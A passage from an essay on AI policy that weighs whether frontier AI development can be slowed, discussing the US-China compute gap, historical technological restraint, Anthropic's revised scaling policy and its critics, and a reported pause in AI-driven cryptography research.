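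On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. China has other sites, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total capacity. Still, a difference this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States would lose its lead the moment it paused.

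Those who doubt that a slowdown is possible can point to how close the followers are. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, even though their developers have less computing power. One explanation is that followers need less of it because they can copy methods that others have found, or train their models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. If so, a leading firm that slowed down would also slow the followers somewhat, but one that stopped for six months could still expect rivals to have caught up by the end.

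Limits on computing power also weaken over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a developer with one-fourteenth of a leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about two and a half years without buying another chip. Smugglers also supply some chips, and Huawei is making more. An inspector can find a large data centre by its power lines, but cannot tell from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A treaty would need inspectors inside, or chips that report how they are being used, and both countries would have to accept that.

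An agreement with China to slow AI development is hard to check, though perhaps no harder than some nuclear agreements were. A slowdown among American developers does not have this problem, because one government can inspect all of them and already regulates the sale of their chips.

### What people have declined to build

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, asked why people who feared a catastrophe from AI spent so little time on the option of not building it, which she called "averting doom by not building the doom machine". She collected cases of people turning down valuable technologies to counter the view that no one ever does. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to a moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments and then wrote rules for the rest. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies,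 without needing a world treaty to stop them, and China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of twin girls. Grace also listed nuclear power, gene drives (genes engineered to spread through a wild population) and geoengineering.

The list does show that restraint happens, sometimes without much coordination, but also that it can do harm. American regulators kept vaccines against strep A out of human trials for about thirty years, while the bacterium killed around half a million people a year, and many people now regret the slow growth of nuclear power. Few of the technologies on the list were making anyone rich when people held back. A country gives up very little money by not cloning people, for example, whereas AI developers would be giving up one of the most valuable businesses in the world.

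Readers who replied to Grace made a different objection, known as overhang. During a pause, chip makers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better methods. Whoever resumes can use all of these improvements at once, so AI may advance faster than it would have without the pause. This is the gradual-release argument applied to development. It is a good objection to a pause that stops only the largest training runs and ends on a fixed date, but it has less force against a limit that also covers the stock of chips or lasts until developers can show that their systems are safe. Another reply was that the cases on the list differ so much that "slowing down" covers several things, some as mild as testing for longer before a release. Developers could do a good deal of that without losing much.

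OpenAI slowed down once, with GPT-4. Sam Altman told US senators in May 2023 that the company had waited more than six months after training the model before releasing it, and that it was not yet training a successor. No competitor overtook it during the wait, but it had a comfortable lead. A company with rivals three months behind would lose much more from the same delay.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

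In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. The company would stop if a model reached a certain level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

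In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call them safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous, and slower laboratory studies ended after newer models had come out. The second was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND has described the highest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

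The new policy still promises delay in two situations. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are worse. This amounts to a promise to slow down if the others do, which can help in an assurance game because it makes a rival more confident that slowing down is worthwhile. But the conditions are so strict that one careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both, and the company says it expects roughly that situation.

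In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge also had an escape clause. The clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in the first version, and from the second version it applied if a rival was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. They also report that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger a costly pause. They disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise that nobody will keep.

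Critics of Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies. Eleven other companies had written similar policies since 2023, which counts against the view that one company's restraint changes nothing. Anthropic counts those policies, and the laws in California, New York and the EU that drew on them, among the old policy's successes. Companies that followed Anthropic in adopting such policies may also follow it in weakening them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the reaction of many outsiders as "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

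Criticism grew in the autumn, and on 8 October Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. The race argument applies to these employees too, because if a cautious engineer resigns, the company may hire someone who worries less. That is a reason to stay if she can change decisions, but not if her main effect is to make the company look careful.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) rightly calls them a rare coalition, because Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence,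 signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed AI up. Some signatories, such as a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, have worked for competitors. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic explained at length on the day, and the company has posted later versions with the changes marked. The charge of racing is accurate, and Anthropic defends racing with the argument set out above.

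In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) responds to that answer. He says AI executives excuse themselves by claiming that they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. He is not sure what is right in such a position, but he argues that anyone who takes it on has a duty to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". Williams and Freund start from a friendlier position and reach a similar conclusion. They argue that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should press harder than it does for a law that slows them all.

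Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on its own. In February, it had declined to promise a unilateral pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay and said it would let safety and security measures keep up. A company that halts release can still train new models and use them in its own research, so it loses less ground in the race than if it halted development. The pause also runs against the case for gradual release, since the public gets no practice with unreleased models.

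### A reported pause in code-breaking research

A narrower slowdown caused a dispute that same week. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the American government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. One fear was that China would steal the results.

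The *New York Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA wanted any further cryptography research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The two companies had issued a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. It announces no pause and does not mention a request for one. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption people rely on online. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before anyone noticed them. They do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.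 The companies have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They add that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had set out the case against a slowdown the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and coordination with the security agencies while engineers prepare repairs, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products,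 though her argument does not depend on that.

It is a better argument here than for frontier models in general, because a weakness in an encryption method exists whether or not anybody has found it, while a more capable model does not exist until someone trains it. Finding the weakness early gives defenders a chance to replace the method. But theft complicates her point, because a rival who might need three years to find a weakness could steal it in an afternoon. A company that searches for weaknesses before it can guard what it finds may therefore shorten the time that everyone has. Restricting access, as the two companies did, deals with this better than stopping would, provided the restrictions hold.

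The episode also has a financial cost. On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption for national security systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make their own moves several years from now, but have brought them forward to the first half of 2027. Organisations with older systems and fewer engineers will have to hurry as well, and nobody has offered to cover their costs. Quantum computers would have forced them to change eventually, so the AI companies have mostly brought the cost forward rather than created it.

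VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, a government is already slowing parts of the race and developers are complying. He thinks this is sensible. But without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are holding back dangerous models or merely inconvenient ones, and foreign governments cannot see this restraint when deciding whether to slow their own developers.

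### Whether the claim brings itself about

A developer's expectations about its rival don't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing is its best choice either way, but they decide the outcome in the assurance game. If each developer puts the other's chance of slowing at 40%, both race, and each takes the other's conduct as proof that it was right. If each puts the chance at 60%, both slow. In this game, anyone who convinces the developers that a slowdown is hopeless helps to make it so, and speakers with more authority have a greater effect. Blumenthal was chairing the subcommittee best placed to propose penalties for racing when he predicted that no pause would happen.

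Investors who believe that AI is coming and that a few winners will take most of the profit also have a reason to pay for the chips that bring it sooner. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale, the largest ever, raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors would probably not have paid that price if they had expected governments to hold the company back. Rivals can now cite the sale to explain why they must raise more, and a company with shareholders to satisfy will find it harder to stop.

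It is impossible to say how much the claim of inevitability drives the race. Customers pay for AI because it is useful, and would do so if nobody had ever called it inevitable. In 2017, long before ChatGPT, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Google declared a "code red" in response to a product that people liked. The claim probably matters most in decisions that could still go either way, such as whether a legislature takes up a licensing bill or whether a company proposes a joint pause to its competitors instead of assuming they would refuse. Anthropic aims to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of rules that would tighten as the risks grew. Such rules could reduce the reward for racing alone and give each developer a reason to expect the others to slow down.
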